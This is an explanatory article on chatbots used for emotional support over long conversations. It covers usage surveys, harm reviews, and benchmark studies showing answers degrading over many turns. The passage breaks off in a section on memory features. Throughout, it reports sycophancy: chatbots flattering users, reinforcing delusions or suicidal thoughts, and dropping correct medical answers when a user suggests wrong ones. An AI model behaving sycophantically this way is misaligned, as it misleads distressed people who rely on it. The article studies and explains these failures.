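# Long chatbot conversations and emotional reliance: how reliable the advice is and what the risks are

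## What a long chatbot conversation is, and who uses one for emotional support

A chatbot is a computer program that answers a person in ordinary language. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a simple early example, picked out key words and turned them into questions, so a user who mentioned their mother might be asked to say more about her. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts that people still found it comforting and empathetic, which surprised Weizenbaum. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. They can discuss a divorce or a panic attack at any hour and at any length, and some people return to the same one for weeks or months. How the software works, who uses it and for what all affect whether the answers stay sound over that time and what the habit does to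 the person.

### What happens at each turn

A turn is one message from the user together with the chatbot's reply. The language model keeps nothing between turns. For each new message, the chatbot's software combines the company's instructions, which the user normally does not see, every earlier message and reply, and the new message into one long text, in that order. The model processes all of it and writes a reply one fragment of a word at a time, adding each fragment to the text before generating the next. The next turn repeats this process with a longer text.

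In symbols, the *n*th reply comes from a probability distribution

*p*(*r*ₙ | *s*, *u*₁, *r*₁, *u*₂, *r*₂, …, *u*ₙ)

where *s* is the company's instructions, each *u* is a message from the user and each *r* is a reply. Everything after the bar is what the model has to go on, and its own earlier replies are in there beside the user's words. Models learn from their training text that writing tends to be consistent: a premise that both speakers accept on page one usually still holds on page ten. So if a reply at turn 5 treats a user's suspicion of a colleague as plausible, that reply is part of the evidence at turn 30, and it makes another reply in the same vein more likely.

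The chatbot soon supplies the larger share of this evidence. If a user writes 50 words at a time and gets 250 back, then by the user's fiftieth message the text contains 2,500 words from the user and 12,250 from the chatbot. The company's instructions have not grown longer.

The context window is the text a model can use when writing its next reply. The largest windows now hold hundreds of thousands of words, more than most people will type in a single conversation, but every window has a limit and some products use a smaller one. Once a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. The user may then refer to something they disclosed on the first evening that the model no longer has, and the screen may not show that it is missing. Models also do not always make good use of what is still in the window, and researchers have measured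 a decline over many turns in controlled tests.

### Sessions and memory features

A session is one separate conversation. Each new session begins with an empty history, so a model with no other software around it has no record of the user's earlier sessions. A memory feature stores notes or past chats and puts some of them into the context window of later sessions, which amounts to adding another term, *m*, next to *s* in the expression above. Some features save short notes ("is going through a separation"), and others search old chats for passages that seem relevant.

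The software's choice of details can matter a good deal. A saved note that a user has attempted suicide gives the model a warning it would lack in a fresh session. A note that a user's sister is plotting against him, saved without the doubts he voiced at the time, later presents an uncertain belief as fact.

A long chatbot conversation can mean many turns within one session or repeated use over days or months, and one can occur without the other. A person who opens a new chat every night for a year with the memory feature off has a long-standing habit, but each response is based only on that night's short conversation.

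### Training on short exchanges, and sycophancy

After a model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it further to behave as an assistant. Much of this later training uses short exchanges because they are more practical. A rater can read one question and two candidate answers in a minute or so, while a conversation of two hundred turns takes hours to read and can go in far more ways. A model that has learned to respond well to a statement of despair in an opening message may not respond well to one after three weeks of friendly talk. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a separate test set of long conversations, which the company chose because failure was more likely in them.

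A common method of later training works from preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second program that gives any reply a score *r*, in such a way that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher, which favours agreement if people like being agreed with. If raters choose the agreeing one of two otherwise identical replies 60% of the time, the formula gives that reply a score about 0.4 higher. Even this small gap can have a large effect, because training pushes towards higher scores and is held back only by a penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that used to agree half the time would end up agreeing about 57 times for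 each time it did not. Real training mixes many aims and seldom reaches this limit, but the arithmetic shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a chatbot.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user instead of being accurate or serving the user's interest. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, attribute it to models that prioritize user satisfaction over safety, health or accuracy. They also cite an argument by Dohnány and colleagues that a sycophantic reply strengthens the user's belief, the user then states the belief more firmly, and the chatbot adapts to the firmer statement. This can feel to the user like outside confirmation, even though the chatbot is only repeating the user's own belief.

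Even a rater who judges single replies perfectly can't mark down a problem that only appears across many exchanges. Reassurance may be the best answer to one anxious question, but giving the same reassurance four hundred times may keep the anxiety going.

### General-purpose chatbots, companion apps and therapy chatbots

People use three kinds of chatbot for emotional support. The first is general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their makers did not build them for treatment, and no regulator has approved them for it. The second is companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer a friend, partner or character. A lasting bond with that character is much of what customers pay for. The third is therapy chatbots, such as Therabot, which deliver a psychological treatment.

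The research on therapy chatbots is at an early stage. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbot Interventions*, a review of purpose-built systems, found 21 studies from 11 countries, most of them on early versions that used cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and action. Purpose-built systems are supposed to have dedicated safeguards, meaning any training, filter, notice or referral intended to prevent harmful replies or respond to a crisis. But according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, little is known about how developers put safety into practice. A good trial result for a therapy chatbot is little evidence about ChatGPT. The categories also overlap in use, since anyone can ask a general-purpose chatbot to play a partner or a therapist.

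People often compare chatbots with human therapists, who do more than listen. A therapist starts with an assessment, asking about history, medication, sleep, alcohol and suicidal thoughts, including things the client did not bring up, and decides whether the treatment suits the client. A chatbot works mostly from what the user chooses to type. A therapist also challenges the client. In treating obsessive-compulsive disorder, for instance, a therapist will often decline to give the reassurance a client asks for, because the relief feeds the compulsion. Therapy also has boundaries. Sessions end and are days apart, the relationship is not a friendship, and the therapist works toward the client no longer needing treatment. If a client is in immediate danger, professional rules and in many places the law require the therapist to act, even if that means breaking confidentiality. A general-purpose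 chatbot can point to a crisis line, but no clinician knows the user or is responsible for what happens next. Diel and colleagues also note that what people type into a general-purpose chatbot lacks the protection that medical data normally has.

*Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) examined beliefs about human therapists and chatbots in a university sample of 1,155 people and a nationally representative sample of 651 adults. Respondents rated therapists above chatbots for emotional support, for teaching coping and relationship skills, and for fitting treatment to the person. They rated chatbots as more affordable. For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no therapist. In an interview for *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School said that only half of those with mental health needs receive treatment, and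 that child psychiatrists are especially scarce.

### How many people use chatbots for support

A study led by Dorit Hadar Shoval found that 29.3% of 584 adults who use generative AI had gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among those in severe psychological distress, the share was 47.0%. The figures are from the preprint, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, and Gawel (2026) reported on the study in November 2026 in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, adds that the respondents were AI users in Israel and that the 29.3% had sought such support at least once.

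A third of AI users is a smaller part of the population than a third of adults, and "at least once" includes people who tried it once and never again. Distress predicted use better than anything else the team measured. People who are anxious about losing others were more likely to seek support from AI, but their distress explained most of that link. People who prefer to keep others at a distance were less likely to seek it, even when they were struggling. The team measured distress and use at the same time, so it's unclear which came first. Still, the result suggests that people who bring their troubles to a chatbot are on average more distressed than other users, which will affect any study that simply compares the two groups.

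In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February, one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation that surveyed 1,343 American adults from 24 February to 2 March, found that 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. Most of the gap comes from the wording, as KFF's figure includes people who looked up symptoms (11%) or compared treatments (10%), which one can do without confiding anything. When KFF asked about talking through personal mental health concerns, as one would with a companion, the share was 9%, close to Pew's. Fewer people, 4%, said they use chatbots for companionship in Pew's chart *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

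The share of adults who get emotional support from chatbots varies more with age than with how the question is worded. A second chart from the Pew survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), shows that 20% of adults under 30 say they do, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and over. KFF found a similar decline with age. It also found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Uninsured adults are younger on average, so age may explain part of that difference.

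Estimates for teenagers also depend on whether the base is all teenagers or only those who use chatbots. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI*. Of these, 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Since 64% used chatbots at all, the 12% is equivalent to roughly 19% of teenage chatbot users.

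RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of young people aged 12 to 21 use chatbots for advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, nervous or stressed", based on a November 2025 survey of 1,009. About as many had received counselling from a professional (19.8%). The chatbot figure includes 18- to 21-year-olds, who use chatbots this way more than younger teenagers do. A student who asked a chatbot how to calm down before an exam could also answer yes to the survey question without thinking of it as emotional support. RAND's examples of chatbots included both general-purpose ones and Character.AI, a companion app, so the figure does not separate the two kinds.

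RAND found 13.1% a year earlier, but the rise may mean less for long-term use than it appears to. HealthDay's *13 percent of U.S. teens, young adults use generative AI* (2025) gives the earlier question as feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", without stress. If that is the full wording, adding stress would by itself have led some more people to say yes. In the earlier round 65.5% of users sought advice monthly, and in the later round about 43% did so at least monthly. That is 8.6% of all young people in the first survey and a little over 8% in the second. On these figures, the share of regular users hardly changed, and nearly all the growth came from people who ask occasionally. Two samples of about a thousand cannot settle the matter, but the rise in use does not show that reliance grew.

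Ranges pooled from several surveys deserve particular caution. Diel and colleagues cite rates of 24% to 48.7% among users. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives a similar range, roughly 25% to 50%, and notes that its surveys covered different populations. Some sampled the general population in Germany and the UK, while others sampled chatbot users in the United States.

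### What company records add

Companies can measure chatbot use from what people type, so their figures don't depend on people's memory or on how a survey question is worded. These figures usually don't count people, though. Anthropic, for example, has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude are affective, meaning that an emotional or psychological need motivates them. This is compatible with Pew's one in ten. If a hundred people have ten conversations each, and ten of those people use three of their conversations for support, then 10% of the people and 3% of the conversations involve support.

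In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for rarer and more serious signs, by user and by message:

| Possible sign in the text | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is higher than the share of messages in each row because a single relevant message is enough to count a person, even if they sent dozens of ordinary ones that week. In the suicide row, OpenAI counted users by explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, but it counted messages more broadly, by explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total.

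Diel and colleagues put 0.15% of users at more than a million people, which would make 0.07% roughly half a million. The 0.15% is a weekly figure. Over a year, the share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people were counted every week, to nearly 8%, if they were different people each week. OpenAI's post does not give the information needed to narrow that range.

Detection errors matter more at such low rates. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others adds about 1,000 false cases. A classifier also misses distress that users never put into words. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods change. They are best taken as a rough order of magnitude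 for the signs that appear in text, and they don't establish whether ChatGPT caused any of them.

### Why people turn to chatbots, and what they think of them

The most detailed figures on motives come from people who used AI for any health question, physical or mental, so they apply only loosely to emotional support. In KFF's survey, 65% of these users gave quick or immediate advice as a major reason, and 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Another 19% could not afford to see a provider (29% of users under 30), and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment (38% of users under 30). In a survey reported in HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information*, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, 14% were unable to, and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

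There is less evidence on why people use chatbots for emotional support. Yu attributes young people's use to chatbots being patient, available without an appointment and rarely harsh. Diel and colleagues likewise list constant availability and a non-judgmental manner among the attractions. They also cite a study by Herbener and Damholdt in which low mood, loneliness and a need to confide prompted Danish high school students to use chatbots this way. A patient, non-judgmental chatbot can be a relief to someone ashamed of a problem, but the same qualities carry a risk, because it may never object to what the person says.

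Most users are satisfied with the help they get. RAND found that 92% of young users called the advice somewhat or very helpful. In KFF's survey, 85% of those who used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied, though only 27% were very satisfied. RAND's researchers caution that their figure may reflect flattery more than good guidance. That caution is justified, because if preference training has taught a chatbot to please, users will tend to approve of it even when its advice is poor. People who feel calmer after a conversation have still benefited, but their approval doesn't show whether the advice was sound.

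Other people often can't judge either. In RAND's survey, 63% of young users had told nobody that they sought such advice. KFF found that 42% of adults who had used AI for their mental health later followed up with a professional. But young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to use a chatbot, so chatbots do not simply replace care.

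The wider public is more doubtful than the users. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt people who use them to cope with loneliness, while 19% thought they do more to help. The figures were 36% and 17% for depression, and closer for stress, at 29% and 22%. Around three in ten were unsure on each question. Adults under 30, the heaviest users, were the most pessimistic about loneliness, with 49% saying chatbots do more to hurt. These are opinions about other people's use, and many respondents will have had news reports of deaths and lawsuits in mind.

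### The harms researchers have named

The review by Diel and colleagues, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, is the broadest catalogue of possible harms so far. The team screened 3,137 articles and kept 119. Of these, 36 deal with dependence on chatbots as social partners, 32 are conceptual, 29 study the use of chatbots for mental health support, 15 concern overreliance on them for thinking tasks, and 7 concern delusions and psychosis. The list of 22 harms comes from the 32 conceptual papers alone, that is, from essays, editorials and narrative reviews. Diel and colleagues sort it into five groups, with some harms in more than one:

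- Psychiatric and psychological harm, such as the reinforcement of suicidal thoughts or delusions, emotional manipulation, addiction, and damage to a patient's relationship with an existing therapist.
- Harm to relationships and behaviour, including emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people, and the mistaken belief that one is receiving therapy.
- Harm to thinking and learning, where people hand over tasks they would otherwise practise.
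- Failures in the chatbot's output: false information, bias, sycophancy, and harmful content that gets past the safeguards.
- Problems of privacy, business and regulation, among them the use of confided troubles for targeted marketing and the sudden shutdown of a service on which people depend.

Emotional dependence here means relying on a chatbot for comfort and either finding it hard to cut back or using it in place of other people, though studies measure it in different ways.

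The number of papers that mention a harm is a poor guide to its importance. Thirteen papers mention data security, and 12 each mention false information and bias. Nine each mention sycophancy, addiction and the danger to people in severe crisis, while one mentions the shutdown of a service. These counts reflect what authors worried about. Diel and colleagues say they do not know how often the harms occur or how much they affect users, who may follow a bad answer, argue with it or ignore it. They also call the conceptual work speculative. The one survey they include in the mental health support category suggested that regular users rarely encounter harmful content.

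The review excluded papers on benefits by design, so it cannot show that harm outweighs help. It also did not grade the quality of the studies, and its raters agreed only moderately on which papers to include (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

Much of the research on chatbots for mental health support doesn't test long conversations. Of the 29 papers on the subject, 18 are vignette or benchmark studies, in which researchers send a chatbot a prepared message or case and rate the reply. They typically open a new chat with no history each time. Real users have old chats, personal settings and saved memories, any of which can change the answer. Diel and colleagues also note that replies get worse after several queries in the same chat.

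## Controlled tests of how answers change over many turns

It is hard to tell from records of real chats whether length makes a chatbot's answers worse, because someone who writes fifty messages probably has a harder problem than someone who writes one. In a controlled test, researchers give a model the same question both in a single message and spread over several turns, then compare the scores. They need questions with a known right answer, so most of these tests use arithmetic, programming or medical exams. These tasks are very different from giving advice about a marriage, but the tests isolate the effect of the extra turns.

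### One question, split into pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known test of this kind in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, first released in May 2025. They took questions from existing tests, where each question gives all its information at once. In one, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour for a snowball fight, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know when he will have 60. A language model split each question into pieces and reworded them as messages a person might type in a chat. The first piece gives the general aim, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and each later piece adds one fact, such as the melting rate. The team then joined the pieces back into a single message and dropped any question on which models scored less than 80% of their score on the original wording. They read and edited the rest by hand.

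In the test, a second language model plays the user. It has all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, picking whichever fits the last reply. If the tested model asks how fast Jay works, for example, it gets that fact next. The tested model isn't told that more pieces are coming. The conversation ends when it gets the answer right or the user runs out of pieces. It can offer an answer at every turn, and the best one counts. This favours the split version, since a single message allows only one try.

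The six tasks were writing a short program, writing a database query, issuing commands to other software, solving a school maths problem, captioning a table, and summarizing about twenty documents with citations. Each of 15 models answered about 600 questions ten times in each condition, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Splitting the question lowered scores by an average of 39% in relative terms, so a score of 90 would fall to about 55. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, went from 96.6 to 72.6 on programming, from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

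The rewording can't explain much of this. When the team put the same reworded pieces into one message as a list, instead of spreading them over several turns, models kept 95% of their original score.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, because the software picks each fragment of text partly at random. Ten runs of one question therefore give ten scores. Besides the average, Laban and colleagues calculate two figures from them:

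- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, *A* = *P*₉₀. It estimates how well the model does when a run goes well.
- Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and the 10th percentile, *U* = *P*₉₀ − *P*₁₀. It estimates how far apart the good and bad runs are.

The scores in this table are invented to show the calculation:

| Condition | Ten invented scores, in order | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
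|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95, 95, 95 | 90 | 95 | 95 − 80 = 15 |
| Split over turns | 30, 30, 45, 55, 60, 60, 70, 80, 85, 85 | 60 | 85 | 85 − 30 = 55 |

The average drops by a third in this example, mostly because the worst runs get worse, while the best runs are nearly as good as before. The real results followed the same pattern. Splitting the questions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, and good and bad runs of the same split question ended up about 50 points apart.

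Aptitude fell only slightly, but good runs may still be rare, because aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs. Four of the six tasks are marked only as pass (100) or fail (0), so a model that passes two runs out of ten on a question still gets an aptitude of 100 on it. A person at home has only one run and can't tell whether it is a good one.

Splitting a question into just two pieces can make a chatbot's answers much less reliable. The team took 31 complicated questions and cut each into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight.

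### Newer models, and users who change their minds

The models in that test were already old when the work won an award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The award committee discussed this and considered the conclusions still relevant, according to *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026). Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20%.

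A separate team reused the six tasks in September 2026. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, found that all five of their models still did worse with split questions. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. These losses aren't directly comparable with the 39% because they are in points rather than percentages and the team marked only the final answer. The newer commercial models lost less than GPT-4o but still scored well below their single-message results. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete questions but didn't have the smallest loss.

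Simulated users in these tests add facts but never take one back. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, added two other things that people do. Their simulated user can revise a detail (a restaurant in New York, no, in Brooklyn) or switch to a related task (now book the table). The researchers build each conversation backwards from an ordinary test question, so that the last turn always arrives at the original request and the original answer key still works. In the versions below, each type of change happens twice. The figures are the percentage of tasks that GPT 5.5 got right:

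| Task | One message | Facts added | Details revised | Task switched | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80 | 76 | 77 | 65 | 71 |
| Searching for information | 65 | 46 | 61 | 62 | 57 |
| Repairing software | 86 | 80 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar loss on maths, from 98% to 82%. When facts were added, GPT 5.5 lost only three points on maths, far less than GPT-4.1 lost in the earlier test, though the two tests split their questions differently. It lost 19 points on search. Some results are based on few tasks. There were only 50 software repairs, so the fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three repairs. The maths result is based on 200 problems, and it is striking because a model that almost never fails such easy school problems failed nearly one in five when the user reached the question indirectly.

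### Why the answers get worse

Laban and colleagues looked through their conversations for habits that went with failure and found four.

Answering too early hurt scores the most. On programming and maths, models averaged 30.9 when they gave a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess at missing details, and those guesses stay in the context window for later turns.

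Models also relied on their earlier wrong answers. When given a new fact, they tended to revise the old answer instead of starting again, and by the end of a split conversation their answers were 20 to 300% longer than answers to the complete question. Even the programs that worked were 27% longer.

The models made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the documents arrived in batches. Of the citations in summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% were to the latest batch, 13% to the first, and 8% each to the second and third. Longer replies were also associated with lower scores on five of the six tasks. Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later treats as the user's requirements.

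These are correlations. For example, the comparison of early and late answers pools different questions, and models may delay answering only some kinds of question. Li and colleagues directly tested one suspected cause, the model's own earlier replies. They took finished conversations, kept every user message, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. If the earlier replies had been making its final answers worse, the new ones should be better.

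Removing the model's own earlier replies raised the average score by 2.7 points, about a seventh of the drop caused by splitting the questions. On the tasks marked pass or fail, it turned 303 of 595 failures into passes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. It helped a great deal with commands to other software and made results worse in programming, where an earlier draft is presumably useful. A model's own replies are therefore a cause of the decline, but removing all of them is a crude remedy because they also contain useful work.

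Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This overstates the effect, because some failed conversations turn out better when rerun unchanged. In a smaller check with one model, they compared each edited replay with an unedited one, and editing still gained 8.5 points on average. Of 219 single edits, 57 helped, 35 hurt and 127 made no difference. Replacing an older reply was about as likely to change the result as replacing a recent one.

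*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the decline to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of ability. After each turn of the maths conversations, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after the user had added two facts and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches of task. Misunderstanding therefore explains some of the decline when the task changes, but little of it when the user is only adding details.

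### Lowering the randomness and repeating the facts

A setting called temperature controls how random the software's replies are, and at zero the software picks the likeliest fragment nearly every time. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 for questions in one message. For split questions, unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, even with the simulated user's temperature at zero too. Small differences between runs remain at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change all the later turns.

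Laban and colleagues also tried having the user repeat earlier facts. When the user restated all of them at every turn, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when the original question was given in one message. The average rose to 76.6 when the user instead waited until the end, told the model that its answers so far were wrong, and listed every fact again.

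In the second result, the last message contained everything the model needed, but the model still scored 14 points below the 90.9 it scored when given the same list at the start of a fresh conversation. This remaining gap came from having the earlier conversation in the context window.

Tack and colleagues saw something similar with a newer model. When the simulated user switched tasks, GPT 5.5 got 65% of database queries right. Restating the user's current request in full at every turn raised this to 75%, still below the 80% it got with one message. Telling GPT-4o in its instructions that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask, helped less, raising its average by about one point.

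### A user who keeps suggesting alternatives

In the tests described so far, the user is always right, but people with a health worry are often wrong and may suggest one theory after another. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on conversations of this kind, built from multiple-choice medical questions. The questions come from an American licensing exam, Indian entrance exams, and difficult real cases in the journals of the American Medical Association.

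The model first sees the full question with two options, the right answer and a wrong one. If it picks the right one, the user brings up another wrong option and asks whether it would like to stick with its answer or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong options run out. To succeed, it has to be right every time. If *q*ₜ is the chance that it gets turn *t* right after getting all earlier turns right, the share of questions that survive *T* turns is

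*C*_T = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*_T.

A model that is right 90% of the time at each of three turns is right at all three only 73% of the time. Guo and colleagues compare how often a model is right at every turn with its score when it sees all the options at once, and call the difference the "conversation tax".

They also wanted to know whether models can recognize a good suggestion. For this they offered a wrong option and "none of the above". If the model correctly chose "none of the above", the user's next suggestion was either the right answer or another wrong one. The table gives percentages for the journal cases:

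| Model | Right with all options at once | Right to the end, one option at a time | Accepts a right suggestion | Accepts a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 76.2 | 92.9 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 52.5 | 94.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 61.3 | 60.2 | 88.2 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 67.2 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 60.7 | 12.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Average of all 17 | 52.5 | 38.9 | 70.6 | 47.7 |

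GPT-4o accepted nearly all right suggestions but also more than half of the wrong ones, so a user could learn little from its agreement. Guo and colleagues use "blind switching" for the extreme case, in which a model accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often, and Qwen 3 is the clear example. On average, the models accepted right suggestions 23 percentage points more often than wrong ones on these cases.

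Three sizes of Qwen 3 all finished at about 12.8%. Random guessing would score 12.5%, because each four-option question takes three correct two-way choices in a row. These models were probably choosing at random in this format, so their scores don't show that many turns wore them down. Excluding them lowers the average loss on the journal cases from 13.5 points to about 7.

GPT-5.2 lost no more than 2.5 points on any of the three sets when there was a specific right answer to keep. It did much worse when the right answer was "none of the above", which it kept through all the wrong suggestions in 69.5% of the American exam questions and 49.0% of the journal cases. GPT-4o did so in 41.0% and 19.2%. Guo and colleagues report very large drops from the single-message scores on this test, but the starting figures in their table match those for ordinary accuracy to the decimal. This looks like a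 copying error, so only the final percentages are safe to use.

The models had to reply with a letter, without working through the case first, and the user never gave a reason for a suggestion. The test of good and bad suggestions stops at the second turn, so it shows that many models judge suggestions poorly, but not that they get worse at it over more turns. The risk of losing a correct answer does build up, because each new alternative is another chance for the model to abandon it. A model that is right nine times in ten is not safe enough for someone who asks every evening whether it could be something else.

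### Many turns, much text, and information in pieces

These tests vary three things that can occur separately in long conversations, though people often speak of them as one problem.

The amount of text is not the main problem in Laban and colleagues' test, since five of the six tasks typically fit within 8,000 tokens (fragments of words), or around 6,000 words, a small part of a modern context window. Li and colleagues tested the effect of length by comparing two changes to a model's earlier replies: blanking them out, and replacing each with the word "Acknowledged" repeated to fill the same space. The gains were nearly the same, 6.8 points against 6.9, so the content of the replies mattered rather than their length. Very long text can also worsen results. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages through conversation, the text can exceed 100,000 tokens, and some models deteriorate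 as it grows. Limiting Claude 4 Sonnet to less text raised one of its scores from 42.0 to 47.8, still well below its 76.1 on the single-turn version, so most of the loss had another source.

Having several turns is not enough to lower scores. Laban and colleagues had two models translate a German document two sentences at a time, and the scores did not fall. Each new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translation unchanged, whereas the fact about melting in the snowball problem changes the whole answer.

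Answers in these tests get worse because information arrives in pieces and bears on what the model has already said. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same decline in question answering, and looking up documents did not remove it. Splitting a question can also change which documents the search finds, so a chatbot that searches the web partway through a conversation may be working from worse sources.

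These tests examine what happens when a user tells a complicated story over twenty minutes, not when a user chats for two hours about unrelated things. Most of the test conversations have fewer than a dozen turns, so they provide no direct evidence about answers at the two-hundredth turn.

### How far this applies to personal advice

Asking a chatbot about a failing marriage differs from revealing a maths problem one line at a time, because there may be no right answer and a good listener's view ought to change as the story comes out. A simulated user also doesn't get upset or hope for a particular reply. The size of the measured decline depends on strict marking, in which one wrong number turns a pass into a fail, while advice can be slightly wrong and still help. Laban and colleagues accept much of this, calling their experiment a stress test and leaving open whether models decline in the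 same way on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

The strongest reason to think these results apply to personal advice is that the most damaging habit in the tests, giving a full answer too early and then patching it, doesn't depend on the subject. Suppose a user writes that her husband controls all the money, and the chatbot replies that this sounds like abuse. Ten turns later she mentions that she ran up debts in secret and that the couple agreed on the arrangement together. This doesn't settle whether she is being abused, but the chatbot should reconsider its first reply rather than patch it. The mistake could pass unnoticed because a marriage, unlike a maths problem, has no answer key to check the reply against.

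The simulated users were also easier to deal with than real ones. They always stated their aim at the start and revealed every relevant fact by the end. Laban and colleagues therefore think their results probably understate the problem, and the later test with users who change their minds fits that view.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses follow-up questions from real patients, provides some evidence that answers get worse over several turns. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5's answers averaged 75.2 for the first question and 59.0 by the second follow-up, while GPT-4o's went from 58.2 to 50.2. Scores fell for all the models. This comparison is less convincing than the other tests because it lacks their control. The follow-ups are different questions from the first one and may be harder to answer.

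It is reasonable, then, to expect the same kind of failure in conversations about personal matters, but we cannot infer how often advice goes bad from a 39% drop in test scores. Measuring that rate requires conversations about distress, with replies judged by clinicians or against written criteria.

When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues suggest asking the chatbot to consolidate everything the user has told it and taking the result to a new chat. This suits programming tasks, but in a personal matter the summary may include the chatbot's earlier interpretation as well as the facts, so users would do better to write the account themselves. If the memory feature is on, the new chat may still draw on earlier conversations.

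## Tests of memory carried from one conversation to the next

A memory feature usually carries a few software-written sentences about the user into a new chat. Later advice then depends on which details the software picked out and how it worded them.

### From a conversation to a note and back

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the usual process. Software extracts notes from past conversations, stores them, retrieves those that seem related to a new message, and inserts them into the context window. If *D* is everything the user and the chatbot have written, *M* the stored notes and *q* the new message, then

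*M* = Extract(*D*),  *R* = Retrieve(*q*, *M*),  reply = Generate(*q*, *R*).

The model writes its reply from *q* and *R*, so anything in *D* that never became a note, or whose note the search didn't find, has no effect on the reply.

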